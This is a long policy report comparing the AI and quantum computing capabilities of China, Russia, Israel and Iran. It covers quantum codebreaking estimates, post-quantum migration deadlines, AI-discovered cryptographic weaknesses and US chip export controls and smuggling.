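Talent rankings depend heavily on whether researchers are counted by country of origin or country of work. Tatarstan's digital minister quoted shares of 47% for China and 18% for the United States, which match the figures that MacroPolo, an American think tank, published for where top researchers took their first degrees. When MacroPolo counted by workplace, the United States came first with 42% and China second with 28%.

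Stanford HAI finds that the United States has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, though Switzerland and Singapore have more per head. The number moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. Stanford HAI attributes this partly to restrictions on H-1B work visas, according to crypto.news (2026). A drop in arrivals takes years to show up in the total, so the United States could keep its lead on this measure for some time after the immigration that produced it has fallen.

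### Papers and patents

China leads in AI publications, citations and patents, according to Stanford HAI. News reports of the 2026 AI Index often gave its share as 69.7% of patents and 23.2% of publications. These figures are probably out of date, because the 2025 edition gave the same ones for 2023. The Next Web also calls the 69.7% a share of "global filings", but Stanford's figure was for granted patents, which are issued only after a patent office examines the application.

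The publication count covers only work in English, so it probably understates China's output. Volume is also a poor measure of quality. Stanford HAI found that American patents had more impact, as measured by citations in later patents. Among the 100 most-cited AI papers, the number from China rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024, which is stronger evidence of Chinese progress than any count of total output. Citations are still an incomplete measure of the frontier, because they miss the many methods that the leading companies now keep secret.

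### Adoption, and Ding's case for it

Adoption is the hardest thing to measure. Hugging Face download counts show which models developers try, but they include automated repeat downloads and omit people who use closed models over the internet. Popularity is also unstable. A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same point.

On GitHub, the main site for sharing software, Americans ran 31.7% of the AI projects with at least ten stars (users' bookmarks) in 2025, and Chinese developers ran 11%. Stanford HAI warns that many Chinese developers use domestic sites that its count doesn't cover. China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web, though many such robots contain little AI.

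Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks adoption deserves more weight than invention. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studies the arrival of general-purpose technologies, which can raise productivity in nearly every industry. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding argues that this happened because the United States trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers and spread machine tools through many industries. Similarly, Japan excelled at memory chips and consumer electronics a century later, but American companies used computers more widely.

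If Ding is right, a seven-month lead in models matters far less than how many firms can use the models and how many engineers can adapt them. This does not necessarily favour China. Ding has argued that China is better at producing new technology than at spreading it, and that observers who judge it by papers and patents therefore overrate its power.

The main reply is that AI may be the first general-purpose technology that can do the research needed to improve itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that automated researchers could compress a decade of progress in AI methods into a year or less. A lead of a few months could then mean a larger gap in ability. If a model's research ability doubles every six months, a rival six months behind has half the leader's ability. If automation cuts the doubling time to three months, a rival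 with the same lag has only a quarter.

For that to happen, research has to keep speeding up even though experiments need scarce chips, and the rival must be unable to copy the leader's progress. Ding's historical cases can't show whether this will happen, because machine tools never designed better machine tools unaided. The lag has held steady at six to nine months, so there is no sign so far that the leaders are getting further ahead in time, but a widening lag would show up late in public models. Ding's argument seems the safer guide to economic strength over decades, but it is much less reassuring about a few years in which AI does most AI research.

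### Taking an index apart

A composite index is meant to settle these disagreements with a single score. Stanford HAI's Global AI Vibrancy Tool is among the best known. Its 2024 version ranked 36 countries, with the United States first, China second and Britain third. It used 42 indicators in eight groups: research, the economy, infrastructure, education, policy, responsible AI, diversity and public opinion. The tool puts every indicator on a common scale, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. Users can change the weights, which is useful because no set of weights is correct.

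Rescaling the figures already involves a choice. If the American figure is set at 100, China scores 60 for notable models in 2025 and 4 for private investment. Another tripling of American investment would cut China's investment score to little more than 1, even if Chinese investors spent as much as before.

The weights can then reverse a ranking. Take two imaginary countries, one strong in research and the other in investment:

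| Country | Research | Investment | Score at 70% research, 30% investment | Score at 40% research, 60% investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 30 | 65 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 70 | 56 | 62 |

Country A leads whenever research has a weight above 57%, and B leads below that. Neither has done anything different.

Now suppose B is a closed state that doesn't publish its investment. With the second set of weights, B scores 20 points instead of 62 if the index counts the missing figure as zero. If the index uses only the research score, B scores 50, level with A. If the compiler guesses the missing figure, B's rank depends on the guess.

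Data gaps affect all the states in this report except Israel. Counts of English-language papers, GitHub projects and private investment miss part of what China does. Russia's military AI budget is secret, and LinkedIn, a common source of talent data, has been blocked there since 2016. Estimates of Iran's spending can vary 14-fold depending on the exchange rate used. Policy indicators can overstate a country's effort, because a government can improve its score by publishing a strategy that it never funds.

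Quantum technology counts for little in such rankings. Harvard's Belfer Center included it in a 2025 index of five critical technologies but weighted it at 5%, compared with 25% for AI and 35% for semiconductors.

### Better numbers than the qubit count

A qubit count measures a quantum computer's size, but not how long it can calculate before an error ruins the result. Russia's 70-qubit ion computer can run about 17 two-qubit operations before an error becomes more likely than not. A machine with a 99.7% success rate per operation could run about 230, and would be far more useful even with fewer qubits.

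IBM's "quantum volume" combines a machine's size and accuracy in one measure. It is based on the largest square circuit (one with as many layers of operations as qubits) that the machine can run reliably. This is a fair test for small machines, but it doesn't work for large ones because an ordinary computer has to check the answer.

The best single measure of a machine with error correction is probably the suppression factor, Λ. In the surface code, the most common error-correction method, engineers describe the size of a logical qubit by its distance, d, and each logical qubit needs 2d² − 1 physical qubits. Each time the distance grows by two, the logical error rate falls by a factor of Λ. A machine is below the threshold if Λ is greater than 1.

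Google reported a Λ of 2.14 for Willow, and USTC reported 1.40 for Zuchongzhi 3.2. If both started from the same error rate and Λ stayed constant as the machines grew, USTC would need about three and a half times as many physical qubits as Google for each logical qubit with an error rate of one in a million. Willow's distance-7 logical qubit had an error rate of 0.143% per cycle of checks. Reducing that to one in a million would take Google ten more steps, which means a distance of 27 and 1,457 physical qubits. With a Λ of 1.40, the same improvement would take 22 steps, a distance of 51 and 5,201 qubits.

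Even Λ does not measure speed or the ability to calculate with several logical qubits at once. A buyer will want to know how many logical qubits a machine has, how many operations they can perform before failing and how long those operations take.

### The four states compared

| Measure | China | Russia | Israel | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Six to nine months behind the United States | Own large models, none at the frontier; Yandex built one on Alibaba's | Open Hebrew and Arabic models; a national foundation model planned | Small models, including Persian versions of foreign ones |
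| Compute | Large and growing, with weaker chips | Foreign chips through third countries, at higher prices | Legal access to Nvidia; about 4,000 processors in the national machine | Smuggled chips |
| Money | $12.4bn of private AI investment in 2025, plus state funds | $4.3bn of AI spending forecast for large companies in 2027 | $15.6bn of venture capital in 2025, for all technology | $28m forecast for all start-ups in 2025 |
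| Talent | Trains more top researchers than any other country | Lost about a tenth of its IT specialists in 2022 | 120 researchers in core AI fields | 44% of graduates planned to leave in a 2021 survey |
| Papers and patents | First in the world by volume | Target of 450 papers at leading conferences by 2030 | Few academic researchers, which limits output | Many papers, about a fifth of older ones never cited |
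| Adoption | About 41% of Hugging Face downloads | Yandex's app among the ten most used in one ranking | New institute to bring AI into public services | Ministry assistants; hacking and propaganda, often with foreign models |
| Quantum | Error correction below the threshold; largest communication network | 70 and 72 qubits, with error rates of 3.9% and 6% | Shared centre to test at least three types of computer | Two laboratories announced, neither for computing |

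China ranks first among the four countries on every measure. The one apparent exception is funding, where Israel's figure is larger but covers all technology companies, while China's covers only AI.

Whether Russia or Israel ranks higher depends on the purpose of the ranking. Russia has trained a large language model from scratch and built its own quantum computers, so it does better on technology that a foreign government can't switch off. Israel has legal access to the best chips and raised about $1,500 of venture capital per inhabitant in 2025, so it has much better prospects of improving. Iran is last on most measures, but its top three universities have more AI citations than Russia's top three. A ranking based on citations alone could therefore put Iran ahead of Russia, which has far more money, better chips and larger models.

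## What a lead in codebreaking would give a state

Codebreaking is the main strategic reason to care who builds a large quantum computer first. A state that had one before its rivals changed their encryption could read their diplomatic and military messages, including old ones it had recorded. It could also forge digital signatures, which let a phone check that a software update comes from the manufacturer. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) lists electronic passports, web traffic and access to cloud servers among the other systems at risk. Of China, Russia, Israel and Iran, only China has shown error correction below the threshold and so has a visible path to such a machine.

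### Why finding a period breaks a code

Most secure connections begin with public-key encryption. Each user publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message or check a signature, and keeps a second key private. In RSA, one such system, the public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can calculate the private key. Multiplying primes is easy, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from a 2,048-bit (617-digit) N.

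In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could find the primes by solving a different problem. The method works like this for N = 21:

1. Pick a number, say 2, and divide its successive powers by 21, keeping only the remainders. They are 2, 4, 8, 16, 11, 1, and then 2, 4, 8 again. The pattern repeats every six steps, so the period is 6.
2. Raise 2 to half the period: 2³ = 8.
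3. Subtract one and add one, which gives 7 and 9. Their product is 2⁶ − 1 = 63, which must be a multiple of 21 because 2⁶ leaves a remainder of 1.
4. Find the largest number that divides both 7 and 21, which is 7, and the largest that divides both 9 and 21, which is 3. These are the two primes.

Sometimes the period is odd or the last step gives nothing useful, and then one starts again with another number.

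An ordinary computer can do all of this quickly except find the period, which for a real key may be hundreds of digits long. A quantum computer puts a group of qubits into a combination of all possible powers and calculates the remainder for all of them in one run. Reading the qubits at that point would give a single random result, so the computer first applies a quantum Fourier transform, which makes the paths to most outcomes cancel out. The remaining outcomes are spaced at intervals that depend on the period, so an ordinary computer can work out the period from a few of them. A related method breaks elliptic-curve encryption, a newer system with shorter keys. The mathematics is not in dispute, and *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) translates it into a language for computer-checked proofs.

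Public-key encryption usually protects only the exchange of a key for a faster cipher such as AES, which encrypts the message. AES is much harder for a quantum computer to break. According to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026), attacking its 128-bit version takes about 2⁶⁴ sequential steps. At a million steps a second, that is more than half a million years. A codebreaker would therefore attack the key exchange and use the recovered key to read the message.

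### How large the machine must be

Gidney and Ekerå (2019) estimated in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million physical qubits. Gidney (2025) lowered the estimate in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* to under a million qubits running for less than a week. Both estimates assume a flat grid of qubits, each linked to its nearest neighbours, with errors in 0.1% of operations and a round of error checks every microsecond.

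Gidney, who works at Google, saved qubits partly by using approximate arithmetic and packing idle logical qubits more tightly, but much of the reduction came from accepting a longer run. Twenty million qubits for eight hours is 6.7 million qubit-days, and a million qubits for a week is 7 million. The 2025 figures are upper limits, so the total probably fell, though by much less than a factor of 20. An intelligence agency would gladly accept a slower machine to have one years earlier.

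Four groups published further RSA estimates in 2026. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) uses error-correcting codes that pack more logical qubits into the same hardware. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does the same with atoms, which laser beams can move but which work about a thousand times more slowly. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) comes mostly from researchers at Alice & Bob, a French company whose "cat qubits" strongly suppress one of the two main kinds of error. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (Sharma and Lau, 2026) assumes the same hardware as Gidney and improves the calculation.

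| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Time | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid, 0.1% errors |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Same |
| Webster and colleagues, 2026 | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month | Long-distance links between qubits |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | RSA-2048 | 102,000 | 97 days | Movable atoms, checks every millisecond |
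| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | RSA-2048 | 23,000 | 3 days | About a century between bit flips |
| Sharma and Lau, 2026 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | 2.7 days | Same as Gidney |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | About 20 minutes | Same as Gidney |

The lowest qubit estimates depend on hardware that nobody has built. Babbush and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, note that Webster's design needs ten links per qubit, and nobody has yet demonstrated seven in a superconducting machine. Pappalardo and colleagues assume a century between bit flips, which they concede is far beyond anything measured. With an hour between flips, their design would need about 45,000 qubits. On Gidney's assumptions, progress on breaking RSA has been modest. In Sharma and Lau's model, his original settings take 3.1 days, and their improvement cuts that by about 14%.

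Elliptic-curve cryptography is the more urgent worry. Most new systems use it because its keys are short, and Babbush and colleagues reduced the number of qubits needed to break it almost 20-fold compared with earlier work. But that would still take half a million qubits, more than a thousand times as many as today's best processors, which have at most a few hundred.

Speed would also limit what a state could read. One machine could break about 135 RSA keys a year at 2.7 days each, or nearly 23,000 elliptic-curve keys at 23 minutes each, the time for the slower of Google's two variants. But modern web connections use a fresh key for every session, so even 23,000 keys would decrypt only a tiny part of a large archive, and analysts would have to choose their targets. Breaking a long-lived key that signs software updates would be a much better use of the machine's time.

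### Recording now, reading later

A state can record encrypted traffic today and store it until it has a machine that can break the encryption, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the US National Security Agency (NSA) thinks adversaries are already doing this.

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, reduced the problem to an inequality. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the years an organisation needs to change its systems, and z the years until a codebreaking machine exists. Data are exposed if

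x + y > z

Suppose a ministry's files must stay secret for 10 years, replacing its encryption will take 5, and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption is 12 years away. Since 10 + 5 is more than 12, some files are exposed. Files encrypted today are safe, because they stop being sensitive two years before the machine arrives. But files encrypted with the old system between year 2 and year 5 will still be sensitive in year 12, when a rival that recorded them could begin to read them. The last of them must stay secret until year 15. The ministry could close the gap by finishing the change in two years, or by moving its most sensitive files first.

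Nobody knows z, the number of years until a quantum computer can break today's public-key encryption. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that a quantum computer could break 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography between 2027 and 2033. Even if 2033 is right, z is only 7, so a rival that records the ministry's encrypted messages today could read them in seven years. Any that must stay secret for ten years would be exposed three years too early, however fast the ministry changes its encryption.

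Signatures are different because an attacker gains nothing until a quantum computer able to forge them exists. An organisation that replaces its signature system before then loses nothing, so the test is whether the time needed to replace it (y) is greater than the time until that computer exists (z).

### A 22-bit alarm

Headlines can badly distort estimates of when a quantum computer will be able to break current encryption. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai University published a paper in Chinese on factoring with a quantum computer made by the Canadian company D-Wave. That October, news reports announced that Chinese scientists had broken "military-grade" encryption, although the researchers had factored only a 22-bit number.

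A 22-bit number is smaller than 4.2 million, and a phone can factor one in a fraction of a second by trying the 309 primes below 2,048. Ordinary computers had factored an 829-bit number four years earlier.

The D-Wave machine has more than 5,000 qubits, but it is an annealer, a device that looks for the lowest-energy arrangement of its qubits, and it cannot run Shor's algorithm. The Shanghai team instead rewrote factoring as an optimisation problem that an annealer can attempt. Nobody has shown that this method beats ordinary computers as the numbers grow, so the paper did not threaten real keys or give any reason to think China was ahead.

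### The weaknesses that AI found

The alarm of December 2026 has much better evidence behind it, and it began with AI models rather than a quantum computer. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so patching one product would not remove them. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, and they do not see an immediate threat to the public.

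They had told the US government first. On 2 December the NSA and two other agencies said the discoveries affect some cryptography in use but "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also told operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. A day later Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Whitehouse would not say whether an attack would need a quantum computer.

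A weakness in encryption may make an attack easier but still impractical. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. They spoke two days before the companies' statement, but outsiders cannot judge from that statement how serious the flaws are.

Still, states can no longer safely assume that quantum hardware is the only route to breaking public-key encryption. In Mosca's inequality, z must be the time until anyone can break the system by any method, and qubit counts are of little use in estimating that. A state with a weak quantum programme but strong AI models might be the first to break it. Chinese models have trailed American ones by six to nine months. If finding these flaws depends mainly on a model's general ability, a Chinese laboratory could find them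 after a similar delay. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish changing their own systems in the first half of 2027, which leaves them little margin.

AI is also reducing the computing resources needed for quantum codebreaking. Google withheld the details of its elliptic-curve attack, publishing only a cryptographic proof that it had a circuit of the stated size. Long and colleagues then ran an open contest in which more than 100 people, working with AI agents, improved the most demanding part of such an attack. They scored each design by multiplying the number of logical qubits by the number of its most demanding operations. By late July 2026 the contestants had cut the score by 86%, to about half the figure for Google's secret design. The contest design and Google's are not strictly comparable, but a version closer to what a full attack needs also used fewer qubits and operations than Google's.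 André Schrottenloher also published an open design with figures comparable to Google's, so Google's secrecy held others back for a few months at most.

### Who is changing systems, and by when

In 2024 NIST published standards for post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers. The newly found weaknesses do not affect these standards. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reports that eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, have backed a faster move to them.

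| Who | What must change | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | Newly bought equipment | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| US federal agencies | Key exchange in the most important systems | 2030 |
| US federal agencies | Signatures in the same systems | 2031 |
| US federal agencies | Everything else | 2035 |
| European Union | High-risk uses | End of 2030 |
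| Britain | Highest-priority systems, then all | 2031, then 2035 |

*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the NSA rules that set the January date. An executive order that Trump signed in June set the deadlines for federal agencies. If a codebreaking quantum computer arrived in 2033, the end of the range that Long and colleagues cite, the slowest American agencies would be exposed for up to two years.

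China is developing its own cryptographic standards. In February 2025 a Chinese cryptography institute asked researchers around the world to propose new algorithms. Beijing has an obvious reason to avoid standards from a government that spies on it, and a different design might survive if someone broke the American one. Such a break is a real possibility. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on lattice cryptography, the basis of the main new standards. The company sees no practical danger today but wrote that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". But fewer outsiders may try to break a separate Chinese standard, and cryptographers trust a system only after many attacks on it have failed.

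China also relies more than any other country on quantum key distribution (QKD), through the network described earlier. QKD's security depends on physics, so neither Shor's algorithm nor a mathematical flaw found by AI would break the quantum link. But QKD cannot sign software updates, and the devices at each end need another way to authenticate each other. China therefore still has to replace its public-key systems, as does Russia, whose national signature standard uses elliptic curves.

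Defenders can copy a good algorithm to millions of devices at little cost, while an attacker needs an expensive machine and has to break keys one by one. The defenders' difficulty is finding every old system, including equipment they can't update. *Cryptographic agility*, a December 2026 NCSC post, advises British organisations to plan for swapping algorithms again, because cryptography is changing faster than they are used to. Once a rival has changed its systems, a codebreaking lead helps only against any it has not yet changed and against traffic recorded earlier. The lead is worth most in its first years, provided the rival doesn't know about it.

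### Why a secret lead would be hard to detect

Public demonstrations may give little warning. Babbush and colleagues argue that quantum computing advances in jumps, as engineers solve one scaling problem after another. A team that had solved them all might go very quickly from breaking a 32-bit elliptic curve to breaking a 256-bit one, so they think a public demonstration at 32 bits could be a sign that it is already too late to change systems. They also expect laboratories to publish less as they get closer, and latecomers to catch up partly through espionage.

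Watching for stolen cryptocurrency, which has been suggested as a possible first sign of a codebreaking machine, would probably catch a thief but might miss an intelligence service. An intelligence service has every reason to leave the money alone, since an obvious theft would prompt its targets to change their encryption. A large quantum computer leaves other traces, such as orders for specialised equipment and physicists who stop publishing, but these become harder to detect as the required machine shrinks from 20 million qubits towards 100,000.

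A mathematical discovery leaves almost no outward evidence. An AI model can make one in an ordinary data centre, and the result may fit in a few pages. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, asks whether the NSA already knew about the flaws that the companies reported. The NSA both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, so it would have had reasons both to keep quiet and to warn people. Outsiders can't tell which it did, and would find it no easier to tell what Chinese or Russian codebreakers know.

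## Export controls, alliances and technology transfer

A government that can't tell how far a rival has advanced will often prepare for the worst. Even defensive preparations then alarm the rival, which responds in kind, and both end up less secure. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the problem is most severe when nobody can tell defensive equipment from offensive. AI chips fit that description because the same chips can be used to run a hospital's software or plan air strikes.

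American controls on exports to China are the best test of whether AI competition follows this pattern. If it does, the restrictions should lead China to become more self-reliant, and credibly relaxing them should slow that shift.

### What the United States restricts

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which technologies require an export licence. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the modern rules began on 7 October 2022 with limits on advanced chips, the tools for making them and the computers that contain them. The US government has changed its approach several times since.

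| Date | American step |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking tools |
| October 2023 | Tighter and broader limits on chips |
| September 2024 | Licences for advanced quantum computers and some of their parts |
| December 2024 | More limits on chipmaking tools and on the memory that AI chips need |
| January 2025 | Investment limits take effect; a worldwide chip-licensing plan, never enforced |
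| April–July 2025 | Block on the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China, later lifted |
| January 2026 | Rules for licensed sales of the stronger H200 |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies |

US export controls cover chips made in Taiwan because the United States claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology. Restricting chipmaking tools requires more help from allies. American companies add 41% of the value in the toolmaking industry, and European and Japanese companies add 24% each, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. A Chinese factory could replace many American tools with imports from the Netherlands or Japan if the Dutch and Japanese governments allowed it.

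The quantum controls are narrower. The smallest machines that need a licence under the September 2024 rule have 34 qubits and make no more than one error in 10,000 two-qubit operations. Russia's 70-qubit ion computer makes about 390 errors in the same number of operations. In May 2024 BIS had also added USTC, China's leading quantum university, to its Entity List, which requires American suppliers to seek a licence before selling to it. More than a year later, USTC still achieved error correction below the error-correction threshold. Chinese machines rely on imported components, so the controls may have slowed the work, but nobody has measured by how much.

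The investment limits come from an August 2023 order by President Joe Biden, which banned some American investments in Chinese AI, chip and quantum companies and required investors to report others. Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025 and extended it to Russia and Iran, among other countries. Dollar-denominated funds raised nearly 14% of Chinese venture capital in 2021 and barely 1% by early 2025, according to Wang, who notes that many investors left before the order took effect. Wang doubts the limits will change much, because Chinese AI companies can raise money from the state.

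### The rules in late 2026

On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, the most powerful AI chip Washington had approved for sale there, according to McGuire in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the terms in January. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States, and buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

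Chinese companies could also rent better chips abroad, usually legally. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials began to map these arrangements in August, after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Carnegie Endowment (2026) had already set out the case for not restricting them, which is that renting lets the US government see what Chinese companies are doing, keeps American cloud providers in business and gives Washington access it can withdraw later.

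In November the administration decided to withdraw it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the new rule, explains that the rule covers data centres anywhere that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Anyone who knowingly supplies such a data centre with advanced chips now needs a licence.

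"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores just under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 H100s. That is plenty for most businesses, but training a frontier model takes tens of thousands. Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between sites, because the rule treats linked data centres as one. Those already over the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

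Chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. The same rule abolished the export category for AI model weights.

Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that the administration is divided over chip sales and that officials were preparing for Chinese retaliation in the week of Trump's visit. The BIS press release (2026) unusually credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. The rule may change again, since public comment is open until January 2027.

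### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how many banned chips have entered China. The first starts with the chips that prosecutors and journalists say have gone missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It discounts doubtful allegations, then scales up the total, assuming that between 10% and 80% of smuggling is discovered. The second multiplies the number of dealers on China's grey market by the volume each handles.

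The two methods give medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of China's AI compute, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The first method depends most on the detection rate, which is an educated guess based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Licensed sales are much smaller. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that about 40,000 H200s entered mainland China in the 11 months after Trump approved their sale.

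Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, shows how hard it is to tell smuggling from renting. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, and rented computing power to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. When Nvidia audited it in late 2025, about 50,000 chips were missing. Nvidia later said it had found substantially all of them at other warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. C4ADS (2026), an American group that investigates illicit trade, also found Chinese universities among the buyers of restricted chips.

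Trade statistics support the suspicion of large-scale chip smuggling, though less strongly than some headlines suggest. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. Much of this gap has an innocent explanation, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was first shipped. But servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests AI hardware. The article also estimates that China has more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, although its publisher, SemiAnalysis, sells the data behind that figure. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* is more cautious and finds the trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled through Malaysia.

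Renting may matter even more than smuggling. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's computing power at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, an eighth of the world's total, including chips that its companies use abroad. Epoch's figures imply that China had bought legally or made about 1.2 million by the end of 2025. Subtracting those and 660,000 smuggled chips leaves roughly 900,000 rented ones, a third of China's total. This estimate is rough because the two groups use different methods, but it suggests that the November rule could hurt. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and data-centre owners with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips.

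### Huawei's memory problem

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

Export controls on chipmaking tools explain much of the difference. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, can't get the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon (lithography machines), so it fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. Memory is an even tighter limit this year. An AI processor needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it to supply data quickly enough, and Chinese companies make very little of this memory. Huawei has designed one version of its latest chip around slower memory.

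Huawei's 2025 flagship AI chip used processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea, much of it stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch expects that stock to run out in 2026. If Huawei then has only Chinese memory, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. The export controls may therefore not yet have had their full effect on Chinese models.

Chinese developers have complained of a shortage of computing power for years. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, and that money had never been a problem. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said serving customers took up most of its computing power, while OpenAI could devote far more to research. Both men had a reason to stress the shortage, since it makes their results look better, but estimates of China's supply support their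 claims.

### Do the controls preserve a lead?

Supporters of the controls, including McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argue that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia and that selling China better chips would give away the advantage. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share has been falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, which leaves out smuggled chips.

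Despite this severe shortage of computing power, Chinese models lag by only six to nine months. Smuggled chips and rented computing power partly explain why the lag is so short, as does the ease of copying published methods. A shortage may also limit the number of customers a company can serve more than the quality of its best model. The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, but the compute gap greatly overstates how far behind they are.

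The opposing argument is that export controls created a market for Huawei's chips. Chinese companies that cannot buy Nvidia's chips may buy Huawei's instead, and Huawei can spend the revenue on research. The brokerage Bernstein projects that Nvidia's share of Chinese AI chip sales will fall from 39% in 2024 to 8% in 2026 while Huawei's reaches about half, according to Park's *The Great Decoupling*. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, says he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims for 70% self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028.

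This argument applies mainly to controls on finished chips. Huawei already has more chip orders than it has memory to fill, so extra demand does little to raise its output in the short run. Controls on chipmaking tools and memory limit how much it can supply and make frontier-scale chip production more expensive. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* forecasts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable.

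The value of the controls therefore depends largely on when the most important advances in AI arrive. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls were always about advanced AI and that chips are only the means. If those advances come before 2030, while Huawei is still three or four years behind Nvidia, the controls will have worked at the right time. If they come in the late 2030s, the United States may have given up its customers and its leverage for a lead it no longer has.

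### Is this a security dilemma?

American export controls appear to have sped up China's drive for its own chips rather than started it. The Big Fund, China's main chip investment programme, dates from 2014, before the controls. China's AI fund appeared within days of the tightening of January 2025, so officials had presumably planned it earlier.

Relaxing US export controls has not slowed China's drive for self-reliance in AI chips. When Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in July 2025, Beijing restricted imports of it. After Washington also allowed sales of the H200, Chinese planners drafted a quota for domestic technology in new data centres, and in May 2026 nine Chinese AI chips passed a security review for use in sensitive sectors, according to The Next Web's *China is drafting a $295bn plan to build AI data centres* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing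 Export Control Landscape* (2026) concludes that H200 sales ease China's chip shortage for now but don't appear to change its push for self-reliance.

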